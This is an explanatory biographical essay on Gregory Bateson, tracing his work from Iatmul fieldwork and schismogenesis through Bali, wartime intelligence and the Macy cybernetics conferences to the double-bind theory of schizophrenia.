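# Gregory Bateson: a working life from Cambridge anthropology to cybernetics and the ecology of mind

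## What did Bateson learn from Cambridge, New Guinea and Bali?

Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was an English anthropologist who spent most of his career outside anthropology. He trained as a zoologist, did fieldwork in New Guinea and Bali, and later worked in American wartime intelligence, psychiatric institutions and centres for the study of animal behaviour. He helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Outside anthropology he is probably best known for the "double bind", a theory that traced schizophrenia to contradictory messages within the family. Throughout his career he kept returning to the problem of how people, animals or groups shape one another by responding to one another.

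The dates below come from the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Gregory Bateson Papers*, which describes the collection at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

| Years | Post or fieldwork | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1924–1926 | Galápagos expedition; anthropology student at Cambridge | Finches; training under A. C. Haddon |
| 1927–1930 | Fieldwork in New Britain and New Guinea | Baining, Sulka and Iatmul peoples |
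| 1931–1937 | Research Fellow, St John's College, Cambridge | *Naven* (1936) |
| 1936–1939 | Fieldwork with Margaret Mead in Bali and New Guinea | *Balinese Character* (1942) |
| 1940–1943 | American Museum of Natural History and Museum of Modern Art, New York | Analysis of field material and of films |
| 1943–1945 | US Office of Strategic Services, Asia | Wartime intelligence |
| 1946–1948 | Visiting posts, New School for Social Research and Harvard | Early cybernetics meetings |
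| 1948–1949 | Langley Porter Clinic, San Francisco | *Communication* (1951), with Jurgen Ruesch |
| 1949–1963 | Ethnologist, Veterans Administration Hospital, Palo Alto | Schizophrenia and family communication |
| 1963–1964 | Communication Research Institute, Virgin Islands | Dolphins |
| 1965–1972 | Oceanic Institute, Hawaii | *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972) |
| 1972–1978 | University of California, Santa Cruz | Teaching |
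| 1978–1980 | Esalen Institute, California | *Mind and Nature* (1979) |

### From zoology to anthropology

Bateson's father, William, was one of the founders of modern genetics and named his youngest son after Gregor Mendel. William was most interested in biological form, above all in how symmetry arises, what maintains it and what disrupts it. The Institute for Intercultural Studies' *Gregory Bateson (1904-1980)* (1982), an obituary from the journal *American Anthropologist*, traces the same interest through the son's whole career, in the forms of behaviour as well as of bodies. That seems right, because Bateson would study a village much as a student of form studies an animal, asking how the parts relate to one another before asking what they are made of.

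Bateson took a first in natural sciences at Cambridge and spent part of 1925 studying finches in the Galápagos. The deaths of his two elder brothers had left him to fulfil his parents' scientific hopes, but he wrote to them that year that his interest in zoology was "purely intellectual and not heartfelt". In the second edition of *Naven* (1958), which leaves the 1936 text unchanged, he recalls a railway journey from Cambridge to King's Lynn on which A. C. Haddon, who taught anthropology at Cambridge, promised to train him and send him to New Guinea. The training took about a year and included classes in social psychology with Frederic Bartlett, whose research on memory Bateson later applied to his field material.

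Bateson's first expeditions went badly and produced little. The Baining of New Britain, an island off New Guinea, kept him out of many communal activities and told him little about their religion. The Sulka were easier to observe, but he thought their culture was dying and became discouraged. In 1929 he moved to the Iatmul, on the middle Sepik River in New Guinea, and returned to them in 1932 for another fifteen months. His work there still lacked direction. He admits that when an informant told him a story of sorcery and murder, he did not know what to ask next, which he blamed more on too much scepticism than on too little training. He let people talk about whatever they liked, so his notebooks filled up with thousands of ancestral names.

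Bateson got the help he needed from two other anthropologists he met on the Sepik, the American Margaret Mead, whom he married in 1936, and Reo Fortune. While the three were there, they received from America part of the manuscript of *Patterns of Culture*, in which Ruth Benedict argued that a dominant character runs through all of a culture's customs. The manuscript and his conversations with Mead and Fortune gave Bateson what he called "a vague clue" to what he wanted to do in anthropology, and he tried to follow it up in his last three months in New Guinea.

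### One ceremony, several explanations

The Iatmul of that time lived in villages of 200 to 1,000 people. They had no chiefs, traced clan membership through the male line and had hunted heads until recently. They also highly valued the tie between a mother's brother (*wau*) and his sister's child (*laua*). When the child did something for the first time, such as spearing a fish, planting yams or making a canoe, the uncle might celebrate with a ceremony called *naven*. The fullest version marked the first killing of an enemy.

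Bateson watched one *naven* in the village of Palimbai for a young man who had made a large canoe. Two of his uncles put on the filthiest widow's skirts they could find, smeared themselves with ashes, hung lumps of stale sago pancake from their noses and hobbled about, asking in cracked voices for their "child". Children shrieked with laughter whenever they fell over. The young man had gone into hiding. If they had found him, an uncle would have rubbed his buttocks down the length of his nephew's leg, and the nephew would have had to fetch shell valuables in return. By contrast, most women who take part in *naven* borrow the finest male ornaments, strut, and beat certain male relatives with sticks. One husband complained to Bateson that his wife had worn the serrations off his lime stick, which men rattle in a gourd to sound fierce.

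Why should people congratulate a boy like this? *Naven* gives several answers, each from a separate point of view.

The first concerns social structure. The Iatmul treat some relatives as equivalent, in what Bateson calls identifications. A brother counts as his sister, so an uncle may act as his nephew's mother. A son counts as his father, so the nephew may also stand for the husband of the uncle's sister. Taken together, these identifications mean that the uncle stands to his nephew as a wife to her husband. That makes sense of the gesture with the buttocks and of the uncle's customary cry, "husband thou indeed!"

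A second sense of structure concerns what holds a village together. The Iatmul had three conflicting rules about whom to marry and often ignored them, so nothing ensured that two families joined by marriage would marry again. Villages tended to split along the male line. The uncles who perform *naven* are mostly distant ones, and Bateson suggested that the ceremony maintains old marriage ties that would otherwise lapse. He had no statistics on this and called the chapter's conclusions unproven.

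Neither account explains why the uncle clowns, so Bateson turned to ethos, the emotional tone of a culture, or more exactly the way a culture standardises its members' feelings. In his example of a group of witty young English intellectuals, a sincere remark falls flat while the group is joking, as does a joke once the mood has turned serious. Iatmul men and women differed in ethos. Men were proud, harsh and theatrical, and their harshness often turned into buffoonery. Women were mostly practical and cooperative, though they sometimes enjoyed display.

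A *naven* requires people to perform in public and to show open joy in somebody else's success. Men were used to performing but not to showing such joy, and women the reverse. Bateson argued that each sex handled the unfamiliar part by wearing the clothes of the sex that was used to it. He compared them to fashionable Englishwomen of his day who put on a mannish coat and bowler to go riding. The argument is ingenious, but it relies on reading the feelings of people who were acting a part, a weakness Bateson recognised.

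Eidos, his third main term, is the intellectual counterpart of ethos and refers to the habits of thought that a culture standardises. He roughly estimated that learned Iatmul men remembered between ten and twenty thousand ancestral names, which they used in fierce debates about which clan owned what. He noticed that they varied the order slightly at each recital and, drawing on Bartlett's work, inferred that they did not rely mainly on rote learning. They seemed to think in pictures and movements. In a dispute over the Sepik River, for example, the debaters hung up a shell necklace to represent the river. *Naven* fits this habit, since its performers express an abstract scheme of kinship through costume and gesture.

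Bateson at first thought structure and ethos were separate parts of a culture. To test this, he drew a grid of three pieces of behaviour against three of his categories, forced himself to look at each piece under every category, and found that he could. A man scolding his wife shows ethos, but he also follows rules and affects the unity of the group. The categories were therefore points of view, and treating them as things was what the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead had called the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness". This result seems more durable than some of the explanations of the ceremony itself. Bateson had seen only five *naven*, none of them elaborate, and relied on informants for the grander versions. Guddemi (2009), in *The Ecology of the Anthropological Mind*, still calls Bateson's book a unique experiment in explanation. Most anthropologists came to value it only about twenty-five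 years after it appeared.

### Schismogenesis

Bateson's most widely taken up idea from New Guinea was schismogenesis, his word for a process in which two people or groups react to each other in ways that make their behaviour more different or more extreme. He published it in a 1935 article on contact between cultures, reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972). Other scholars had proposed to study such contact by sorting customs into economic, religious and other kinds. Bateson instead wanted to study the exchange between the groups, and he also counted the sexes, generations and classes within one society as groups in contact.

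He distinguished two forms. In symmetrical schismogenesis both sides do the same thing:

1. Group A boasts to group B.
2. B takes boasting as the proper reply to boasting, and boasts back.
3. A now has more to answer than before, and boasts harder.
4. Unless something restrains them, the rivalry grows until it turns into hostility and the relationship breaks down.

In complementary schismogenesis the two sides do different things that fit together:

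1. A behaves assertively.
2. B's culture prescribes submission as the reply, and B submits.
3. The submission encourages A to assert more, which demands more submission from B.
4. Each side becomes a distorted specialist in its own role and finds the other harder and harder to understand.

Iatmul initiation supplied examples of both symmetrical and complementary patterns. The rivalry was symmetrical between two groups of men who bullied the boys and goaded each other into worse brutality. The relationship between initiators and boys was complementary, because the meekness expected of the boys drew out the men's harshness. Bateson also thought that the women's admiration made the men show off more, which in turn drew the women to gather and admire them. He distinguished a third, reciprocal pattern, in which each group sometimes sells sago to the other and sometimes buys it. Because the roles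 alternate, the exchange balances itself and does not tend to escalate.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that one rival's display has a strength of 10 and each side answers with 1.2 times the display it has just met. The displays then run 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, and the tenth reply reaches about 62. If each side answers with 0.8 times the other's display, the series runs 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1, and the tenth reply is down to about 1. In general, the *n*th reply has a strength of 10 × *r*ⁿ, where *r* is the ratio of reply to provocation, so the displays grow if *r* is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. The same arithmetic works for the complementary form if every second number measures submission.

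Both series contain feedback, a loop in which the effect of an action influences the next action. In the first series, the loop enlarges every departure from calm, which is positive feedback. Such growth is called a runaway if it meets no effective correction. In the second series, the loop corrects the departure, which is negative feedback in the broad sense. Engineers reserve the term for loops in which, at some point, more of one thing produces less of another, as when a governor cuts the steam to an engine that is running too fast.

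In 1936 Bateson already expected schismogenesis, left to itself, to grow exponentially, though he recast the theory in terms of feedback only in an epilogue of 1958. He also saw that Iatmul villages had not broken apart, and that most marriages do not, so something must hold the process back. He borrowed the chemists' term "dynamic equilibrium" for a state in which opposed changes offset each other.

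Bateson suggested several forces that might restrain the process. A little of the opposite pattern might steady a relationship, as when a squire whose relationship with his villagers is unequal and uneasy plays cricket against them once a year. Illness might relieve a marriage between bully and victim by turning it into one between nurse and patient. Two groups that trade fish for sago come to need each other. A common enemy unites rivals, although their quarrel with that enemy can then escalate too. Bateson added that people might stop specialising in their roles once they became aware of the process.

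Bateson applied the idea of schismogenesis widely, to paranoid husbands and their patient wives, to class conflict, and to dictators whose followers push them into ever greater pride. In 1935 he described the nations of Europe as "ready to fly at each other's throats". During the Second World War he tried to use schismogenesis as a weapon.

Bateson acknowledged that his evidence was thin. He had not measured any escalation from start to finish. His only evidence of a widening split between the sexes as a whole was the men's habit of mocking widows' dirges, and he did not know how the widows reacted. He had made his notes before he thought of the theory, so he is unlikely to have chosen his observations to suit it, but this also made them a poor test. In 1936 he had a well-defined mechanism and suggestive cases, but he could not yet say when the escalation would continue and when it would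 stop.

### Bali

Schismogenesis, the escalating pattern of interaction Bateson had described among the Iatmul, seemed hardly to start in Bali. He and Mead worked there between 1936 and 1938, mainly in the mountain village of Bayung Gede. Mead kept detailed written notes while Bateson photographed and filmed, carrying two Leicas and a movie camera, according to *Wrong views of the Balinese corrected* (Steinmayer, 1992). He took around 25,000 photographs, according to *Gregory Bateson* on Monoskop, an online reference work. The pair also shot a short film, *Trance and Dance in Bali*, released in 1952. Bateson's Iatmul notes had suffered from the lack of a plan, but in Bali the two could set a picture of a gesture beside a written account of what led up to it.

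The book that followed, *Balinese character, a photographic analysis* (Bateson and Mead, 1942), runs to 277 large pages. Mead wrote the opening essay on Balinese character, and Bateson wrote the commentary on the plates. He grouped the pictures by theme, so a mother with her baby, a dancer and a carving might share a page if he and Mead thought the same emotional pattern ran through them all. Bateson was again describing ethos, now with photographs that readers could examine as evidence.

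Bateson's most important finding for his theory concerned Balinese mothers and their small children. A mother would tease or coax a child until it responded with affection or temper. Bateson thought that in the West such exchanges usually build to a small climax of love or anger. The Balinese mother's attention wandered just as the child flung its arms round her neck or burst into tears. In the terms of the illustration, the child's display met a reply close to zero and the series ended. He thought that children who repeatedly went through this learned not to expect a climax.

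He saw adults damp conflict in the same way, and developed the point in a 1949 essay, "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State". He reported that two men who had quarrelled might register the quarrel with a local official and agree that whoever spoke to the other first would pay a fine or make an offering. This prevented the exchanges that could have intensified their hostility, though it didn't end the hostility itself. If he was right, escalation is not inevitable when people live together, and a society can teach its members to cut it short.

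In 1938 the couple went back to the Iatmul for comparison, this time to the village of Tambunum, and collected many more photographs and notes. They never published a full study of this material, so the contrast between the two peoples rests on a thorough record of the Balinese and Bateson's earlier, patchier record of the Iatmul.

The portrait of the Balinese in *Balinese Character* has met serious criticism. Half a century later, the American psychiatrist Gordon Jensen and the Balinese psychiatrist Luh Ketut Suryani took up the same questions in *The Balinese People* (1992). BASAbaliWiki's page on the book describes it as a critique that aims to give a more valid account of Balinese psychology, but says *Balinese Character* is still the definitive reference. Steinmayer, reviewing Jensen and Suryani for the *New Straits Times*, writes that Bateson photographed the Balinese "(as he thought)"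 at their typical behaviour. A photograph can show that a mother looked away, but not that she was withholding a response or that her child grew up emotionally withdrawn because of it.

The study's design also gives reason for doubt. One remote highland village is limited evidence for claims about the Balinese in general. The published plates are a small part of the collection, chosen by people who had already formed a view of what they showed. Part of the money came from a committee for research on schizophrenia, which may have encouraged the couple to look for signs of withdrawal. The couple also did not ask the Balinese in the pictures to help interpret them.

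In Bateson and Mead's defence, they printed their evidence on a scale that few anthropologists had attempted, so later readers can dispute the interpretation picture by picture. Bali had also been through war, independence and mass tourism by the time of Jensen and Suryani's study, so some of the disagreement may reflect real change. That does not answer the charge that the couple misread what they saw. Bateson's point about escalation is also separate from the claim about personality. It concerns what one person does after another has acted, which film can show, and it could be true even if Balinese children grew up as warm and responsive as any others. But it draws on many of the same photographs of the same mothers and babies, and a pattern found in Bayung Gede would still need checking in the rest of Bali.

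## How did war work and the Macy conferences change his thinking?

Bateson thought Balinese children learned a general lesson from their mothers' teasing, that strong feeling does not lead to a climax. In 1941 he began to build a theory around such lessons. Mead had written a paper about how anthropologists could help strengthen democracy, for a conference on science, philosophy and religion. She warned that social scientists who work towards a blueprint of the good society commit themselves to manipulating people, and so to denying democracy. She thought they should choose a direction instead, and look for the value of an act in the act itself. Bateson agreed, and in a comment published in 1942 he asked how people come to think in terms of means and ends.

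### Learning to learn

A student who memorises several lists of nonsense syllables, one after another, can get better at memorising such lists. She might get 40 per cent right after ten attempts at the first list, then 50, 57 and 61 per cent after ten attempts at each of the next three. These figures are made up, but the psychologist Clark Hull had demonstrated the effect. Bateson called the progress within a single list proto-learning and the progress from list to list deutero-learning, or learning to learn. He explained that deutero-learning could be measured by plotting the scores on successive lists after a fixed number of attempts at each.

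Bateson believed that a student who learns faster with practice also comes to expect a certain kind of situation and divides up the stream of events accordingly, which he called "punctuating" it. A dog in one of Pavlov's experiments hears a buzzer and gets meat powder a fixed time later, whatever it does. After enough repetitions, it should look for signs of what is coming. A dog in a problem box that gets food only if it lifts its leg should learn to look for ways to bring events about. A dog that must lift its leg when a buzzer sounds to avoid a shock should learn to look for ways to prevent them. In rote learning, Bateson's fourth case, the cue for each act is the learner's own previous act.

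He thought whole cultures might differ in the same way. Westerners mixed reward with avoidance, the Trobriand Islanders of Melanesia saw events largely through "Pavlovian spectacles", and the Balinese combined rote with avoidance. He suggested that even "free will" might be such a habit, and wondered how an experimenter would rig a maze to give a rat a repeated impression of having it.

Bateson had little evidence linking faster memorising of syllables to a person's outlook on life. He conceded that experiments on deutero-learning were "likely to prove almost impossible". He also pointed out that people pick up such habits from example, tone of voice and language as well as from repeated tasks. He was surely right, but this makes it hard to tell which experience taught a given person to be passive or fatalistic. The theory is more useful for classifying outlooks than for explaining where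 they come from.

In a later essay, "The Logical Categories of Learning and Communication", Bateson numbered the levels of learning, with each level defined as a change in the one below it.

| Level | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning 0 | Nothing: the same signal brings the same response | A worker hears the noon whistle and knows the time |
| Learning I | The response to a signal | A dog comes to salivate at a buzzer |
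| Learning II (deutero-learning) | The kind of situation the learner expects | A dog used to experiments masters each new task faster |
| Learning III | The whole system of such expectations | A person comes to see a lifelong outlook as one among several, and can leave it |

Bateson considered Learning III rare. Guddemi reports that he thought it might be possible only for "Zen masters and the like".

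Bateson used deutero-learning to justify Mead's warning. He wrote that using a screwdriver as a wedge does it no harm, but the tools of social planning are people, and people learn. If a government trains children to spy on their parents in order to stamp out some dangerous attitude, the children learn to spy, as the planner wanted. But they also learn what authority is like, and they carry that lesson into every later dealing with it. By the same reasoning, a democracy that manipulates its citizens gets them used to being manipulated and weakens the independence it was trying to protect.

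Bateson noticed that the Nazis' plan would probably not fail for these reasons, because the unpleasant attitudes it taught were part of what they wanted. So he had shown, at most, that manipulation is a poor way to make democrats, not that it is ineffective. He was also unsure how to recognise such independence, and asked whether American petrol stations defying a curfew showed a fine democratic spirit or mere contrariness.

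### Propaganda and intelligence

Neither Bateson nor Mead thought anthropologists should therefore keep out of the war. In *Arbeit an der Kultur*, a history of their partnership, Neidhöfer (2021) describes how they tried to bring American attitudes into line with the war effort. Their methods had to suit American culture and be democratic, never "totalitarian". They also studied Germany from a distance by analysing its propaganda and questioning experts in the United States.

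During this period Bateson compared parents and children in England and America. In England, he suggested, children watch while their parents perform, so watching goes with dependence and submission. American parents watch while their children show off, so watching goes with authority. An Englishman who boasts is claiming superiority, while an American who boasts is asking for parental approval. Bateson called the pattern "end-linkage" and later described it as a turning point. His work on schismogenesis had focused mostly on how intense an exchange became. From 1942 he concentrated on the kind of context it took place in, because the same act could mean opposite things in different contexts.

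In 1943 Bateson joined the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, and the next year he went to Asia. Neidhöfer places him in South-East Asia, working on "black" propaganda, which conceals its origin. One radio station posed as Japanese and followed the official Japanese line, but exaggerated the claims so that listeners would find the enemy's own broadcasts harder to believe. This applied schismogenesis, since the station amplified the enemy's boasting instead of contradicting it.

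On 15 November 1944 Bateson wrote a position paper, which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) released fifty years later under the Freedom of Information Act. It outlined ways for American intelligence to keep gathering information in India after the war and to help maintain colonial order there. Drawing on his ideas about spectators, Bateson noted that Soviet officials in Siberia encouraged native peoples to revive their dances and literature, and then admired the results. He argued that a revival sponsored by the rulers would make the system more stable, while one that grew up in opposition to them could become a weapon, as Gandhi's spinning wheel had.

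Bateson wrote another paper soon after the bombing of Hiroshima. According to Darling, in *The Birth of Central Intelligence*, a history on the CIA's website, he told William Donovan, the head of the OSS, that the atomic bomb would be powerless against subversion, guerrilla tactics, economic pressure and propaganda, and that nations would therefore turn to those methods. He argued that the army and navy could not defend the country alone, and that a third agency should combine clandestine operations with economic and psychological pressure. Bateson wanted the agency under the State Department, whereas Donovan insisted that it be independent of every department. Darling cites the letter as an example of the thinking of the time, so it is poor evidence that Bateson helped to invent the CIA.

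The radio station is easier to reconcile with Bateson's 1941 warning than the India paper is. He had argued against a democracy manipulating its own people, and deceiving an enemy in wartime is a different matter. The India paper is much harder to excuse. Indians were not the enemy, and Bateson was proposing that their rulers encourage their culture to keep them governable, which treats people as tools in exactly the way he had objected to. In his letter to Donovan, he extended the problem into peacetime by calling for a permanent body to do such work. He had also argued that people who take part in a manipulation learn from it, which ought to apply to intelligence officials too.

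Bateson is reputed to have come out of the war disillusioned. Neidhöfer concludes that his experiences led him to reject applied anthropology in every form, unlike Mead, and contributed to the breakdown of their marriage. In both the India paper and the letter to Donovan, however, he looked forward to more intelligence work after the war. If he was disillusioned by then, he kept it out of his official writing. He also made little of it later in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, where the foreword thanks his backers post by post but refers to the war years only as a time "overseas". According to the blog antropologi.info's account of David Price's book on anthropologists in the war, few of them had second thoughts about the ethics of the work, so any real change of heart would have set Bateson apart from his colleagues.

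### The missing half of the theory

Bateson encountered the idea that reorganised his work before he left for Asia. He had been looking for it since *Naven*, where he could explain why rivalry escalates but not why it so often stops.

In 1939, on a visit to England, he came across a mathematical version of the first half of the problem. Frederic Bartlett, his old teacher, threw him a paper by Lewis Fry Richardson across the room "in contempt", as Bateson remembered it. Richardson was a Quaker who had served as an ambulance man in the First World War and worked out the mathematics of arms races in the trenches. In the simplest version, each side arms in proportion to the other's strength, and the cost of its own weapons holds it back:

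*dx/dt* = *ky* − *ax*

*dy/dt* = *kx* − *ay*

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' armaments, *k* is how strongly each reacts to the other, and *a* is what Richardson called fatigue. Adding the equations shows that total armaments change at a rate of (*k* − *a*) times their current level. They grow exponentially if there is no fatigue, and still grow with fatigue as long as *k* is larger than *a*. If *k* is smaller than *a*, they shrink.

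Bateson recognised his own symmetrical schismogenesis in Richardson's equations and wrote to ask about the complementary kind, in which one side's weakness provokes the other. Richardson did the algebra and replied that he did not recommend it to nations, because the instability was very serious. Fatigue restrains escalation in these equations, but only to a limited extent. If provocation outweighs fatigue at the start, it always will, so the equations do not describe a village where quarrels flare up and die down for generations.

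In May 1942 Bateson attended a meeting in New York organised by the Macy Foundation, a medical charity. Its official subject was "cerebral inhibition", which he later called a respectable word for hypnosis. About twenty people came, among them the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie, and Mead. Some of them talked about feedback, and Bateson realised that the idea he had been missing was negative, or self-correcting, feedback.

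A 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out the principle of feedback. A guided missile measures the angle between its course and its target, uses that angle to correct its course, then measures again, repeating this until it hits. It behaves as if it had a purpose, although nothing in the future pulls it along. This mattered a great deal to Bateson, who had written *Naven* under a rule against explaining customs by the ends they served, because nobody could say how an end might cause anything. Feedback made purpose acceptable as an explanation, since the cause was now a loop operating in the present.

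### The conferences

When Bateson came back in 1945, he asked Frank Fremont-Smith of the Macy Foundation for a conference on the subject. Fremont-Smith had just arranged one, with McCulloch in the chair. The first meeting took place in March 1946 and the last in 1953. Accounts of the dates vary, mostly because some writers count the 1942 meeting as part of the series. Guddemi gives 1942 to 1953, while Stewart Brand, the editor of *CoEvolution Quarterly*, says the conferences began in 1947. The guide to Bateson's papers in Santa Cruz is consistent with a 1946 start, since it places his early cybernetics meetings between 1946 and 1948.

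Brand's date comes from his introduction to a conversation he held with Bateson and Mead in 1976, which Kleiner and Brand reprinted in *News That Stayed News* (1986). The conversation is the liveliest account of the conferences, but it should be read with some care. Bateson and Mead were in their seventies, had been divorced for decades and contradicted each other throughout. Bateson said that most of the talk about feedback in 1942 happened over lunch. Mead replied that she had not sat with him at lunch, and had heard what people said in the conference itself. Bateson also dated Alfred Russel Wallace's comparison of natural selection to the governor of a steam engine to 1856, two years too early.

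Jamie Allen, writing in the History of Anthropology Review, points out how carefully the magazine composed an encounter that looks informal. Allen also charges that Brand, Mead and Bateson shared an urge to diagram human relations, which later became digital platforms' harvesting of data about social life. This charge fits Mead better than Bateson. In the conversation, she wants cameras left running on tripods so that other researchers can reanalyse the film, and he retorts that a "dead camera" on a tripod "sees nothing". Bateson is openly defending the photographer's right to select what seems relevant, and critics of *Balinese Character* had complained about this kind of selection.

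Mead remembered three sorts of people at the conferences. The mathematicians and physical scientists, including Wiener, Bigelow and John von Neumann, wanted precision. She, Bateson and some psychiatrists knew enough about groups to notice what was going on in the room. She called the rest gossips, with plenty of intuition and no discipline. McCulloch ran the discussions over several years according to his own plan, and once told the physiologist Ralph Gerard that he could talk the following year.

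Bateson contributed cases from outside engineering and argued that the participants could develop a mathematical language common to all their fields, but he made little headway. When he and Mead asked the mathematicians to look at the pattern in some part of social life, Wiener would answer that they needed a longer run of data. Von Neumann, whose theory of games dealt with rivals who respond to each other, came closest to seeing what they meant. Mead recalled that the psychologist Kurt Lewin picked up the word "feedback" but thought it meant telling a group afterwards how it had done. Lewin died in 1947, and people have used the word in his sense ever since.

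Bateson took away more than he gave. Besides negative feedback itself, he found a way to think about corrections at more than one level. He explained it with an automatic steering machine on a ship bound east:

1. The machine measures the angle between the ship's heading and due east, and moves the rudder to reduce it.
2. The ship is still turning when it reaches due east, so it swings past.
3. The machine corrects the new error, the ship swings back too far, and it yaws across the Atlantic.
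4. A second machine measures how fast the first is reducing the error, and eases the rudder before the ship reaches due east.

The second machine responds to the first machine's corrections, and only indirectly to the sea. Bateson saw the same arrangement in deutero-learning, which changes how an animal learns and only indirectly changes what it does. He soon described both using logical types, Bertrand Russell's distinction between a class and its members.

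Bateson also took from Wiener the principle that one should study the whole circuit. He saw the organism and its surroundings as one loop, which included the person studying it. An engineer works on a box with marked inputs and outputs, but Bateson considered the boundary of the box only a convention. In 1976 he complained that computer science had lost this principle and become a science of inputs and outputs. His account of Wiener's cybernetics is closer to his own later thinking than to the way most engineers used it, so some of the principle is probably Bateson's own.

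### *Naven* again

Bateson returned to the Iatmul in an epilogue to the 1958 second edition of *Naven*. In 1936 he had not explained why a restraint such as the squire's cricket match should be strong enough to counter escalation, or why it should come at the right time. In the epilogue he asked whether the escalation itself sets off the correction.

The earlier example of two rivals, whose displays start at 10 and grow by a fifth with each reply, shows the difference. If every eighth reply is friendly and halves the display, the rivalry still escalates, because the seven increases in between multiply the display by about 3.6. If the friendly reply instead comes whenever the display has passed 20, the series runs 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7, then drops to 10.4 and starts to climb again. The display never settles, but it never gets much above 20. A restraint that depends on the state of the system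 can limit an escalation that a stronger but badly timed restraint might not.

In 1936 Bateson described the *naven* ceremony as congratulation for an achievement, such as killing an enemy or making a canoe. In 1958 he suggested that these achievements were only examples of the real trigger, the nephew's challenge to his uncle. He thought a young man who had risen in the world might start to behave as his uncle's rival, and that his boasting prompted the uncle to dress as a ragged widow and act the part of a wife. In his view, this clowning stopped the boasting by replacing the rivalry with an exaggerated complementary relationship, and it also strengthened the tie between two families joined by marriage.

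The feedback explanation is neater than any in the original book, and it connects the ceremony, the theory of rivalry and the survival of the village, which Bateson had left in separate chapters. But he had no new observations to support it. To show that *naven* is a negative feedback, somebody would have to find that ceremonies become more frequent or more elaborate as rivalry rises, and that rivalry falls afterwards. Bateson had not looked for either pattern during his fieldwork, more than twenty years earlier.

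## What did the Palo Alto project claim about schizophrenia, and has it held up?

In 1948 Bateson began applying his ideas about feedback and levels of learning to psychiatry. He joined the psychiatrist Jurgen Ruesch at the Langley Porter Clinic in San Francisco, and they wrote *Communication: The Social Matrix of Psychiatry* (1951). Bateson wanted to base psychiatry on the work of logicians and linguists, which led him to the principle that people always communicate on several levels at once. If a woman tells a friend where the cat is, her words are about the cat, but he can tell from her tone and the setting whether she is being kind, impatient or funny. Bateson called this second kind of message metacommunication, or communication about communication, and noticed that people seldom put it into words.

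In 1949 Bateson became "ethnologist" at the Veterans Administration Hospital in Palo Alto, California. The director, John Prusmack, let him study whatever interested him, which at first included animals at play.

### Play and logical types

In January 1952 Bateson went to the Fleishhacker Zoo in San Francisco to find out whether animals recognise that their signals are signals. A mammal responds automatically to the scent of a possible mate, but a person can suspect that the scent is perfume. He watched two young monkeys playing. Their movements resembled fighting, but neither monkey took them for a fight. Bateson inferred that they were exchanging some signal equivalent to "this is play".

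He analysed the scene using Russell's rule of logical types. Just as the class of cats is on a different level from any single cat, a signal that marks a nip as playful is on a higher level than the nip, because it sorts nips from bites. The nip stands for a bite, but not for what a bite would stand for, such as anger.

Bateson thought this produced a paradox like that of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans were liars. The message "everything we are doing now is untrue" is one of the things the monkeys are doing. He admitted that the argument broke Russell's rule, since it used "stand for" on two levels as if they were one. It also had a gap, because if the message is false, it follows only that at least one thing the monkeys are doing is true. He answered that animals and the unconscious mind don't follow the logician's rules.

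Bateson probably did not need the paradox. The monkeys only have to tell playing from fighting, and his main point, that one signal can change the meaning of others, holds without it. He also saw how easily such a signal can fail. In the Andaman Islands, enemies made peace by letting each side strike the other ceremonially, and if someone mistook a ritual blow for a real one, the ceremony turned into a battle.

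### The team and its theory

Chester Barnard of the Rockefeller Foundation, who had kept a copy of *Naven* by his bedside for years, gave Bateson a two-year grant in 1952 to study paradoxes in communication. Bateson used it to hire Jay Haley, who had studied communication, John Weakland, an engineer turned anthropologist, and William Fry, a psychiatrist interested in humour. The grant ran out in 1954, and the foundation's staff thought the results too thin to renew it. The team carried on without pay. The idea of the double bind emerged a few days later, while Bateson was writing a "desperate letter" to Norbert Wiener about where to find money. The Macy Foundation then funded the project, followed by the Foundations Fund for Psychiatry and the National Institute of Mental Health.

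Haley connected logical types with schizophrenia. He noticed that patients seemed unable to tell what kind of message they were receiving. In Bateson's example, a girl behind a canteen counter asks a patient, "What can I do for you?", and he cannot tell whether she is offering coffee, inviting him to bed or threatening to do him in. Patients also failed to signal what kind of message they were sending. When Bateson told one man that he was going to a meeting in Honolulu, the man looked out of the window and said that a plane was flying very slowly. Bateson took him to mean "I shall miss you", said without mentioning either of them.

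Bateson then reasoned backwards from the symptom. He used his theory of deutero-learning, or learning to learn, to ask what kind of upbringing would make such habits a sensible response, and his answer was the double bind. Don Jackson, a psychiatrist who joined the work after Bateson had formed the hypothesis, contributed the idea of family homeostasis. On this view, a family resists changes that upset its balance, so one member's recovery may disturb the others. Haley and Weakland worked on the resemblance between schizophrenia and hypnosis, which can briefly cause hallucinations and memory loss in normal people.

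Bateson, Jackson, Haley and Weakland published the theory in "Toward a Theory of Schizophrenia" (1956). They listed these ingredients of a double bind:

1. There are two or more people, one of whom they call the "victim".
2. The experience happens again and again, so that the victim comes to expect it.
3. Somebody gives the victim a command and backs it with punishment, which may be anger or the withdrawal of love.
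4. A second command, also backed by punishment, conflicts with the first on a more abstract level. It usually comes through tone or gesture, and might amount to "Do not see this as punishment."
5. A third command prevents the victim from leaving. A small child could not leave anyway.
6. Once the victim has learned to see the world this way, almost any part of the pattern can set off panic or rage.

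The victim also cannot comment on the contradiction, which separates a double bind from an ordinary dilemma. A clerk given two incompatible orders can point this out to her manager, but a child cannot do so with a mother who treats any such remark as an accusation.

The paper's best-known case is a hospital visit. A young man who had largely recovered from an acute schizophrenic episode was glad to see his mother and put his arm around her shoulders. She stiffened, and he took his arm away. She asked, "Don't you love me any more?" He blushed, and she told him that he must not be so easily embarrassed and afraid of his feelings. He could stay with her only a few minutes longer, and after she left he attacked a hospital aide.

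The four argued that the mother rejected her son's affection by stiffening, then blamed him with her question for withdrawing it. The question also implied that his embrace had not been affection, which made him doubt what he knew about showing love. In her last remark, she described him as afraid of his feelings, although she was the one who had stiffened. He would lose her whether or not he showed his love. He could have escaped by telling her that she seemed uncomfortable when he hugged her, but his dependence on her and years of training prevented it.

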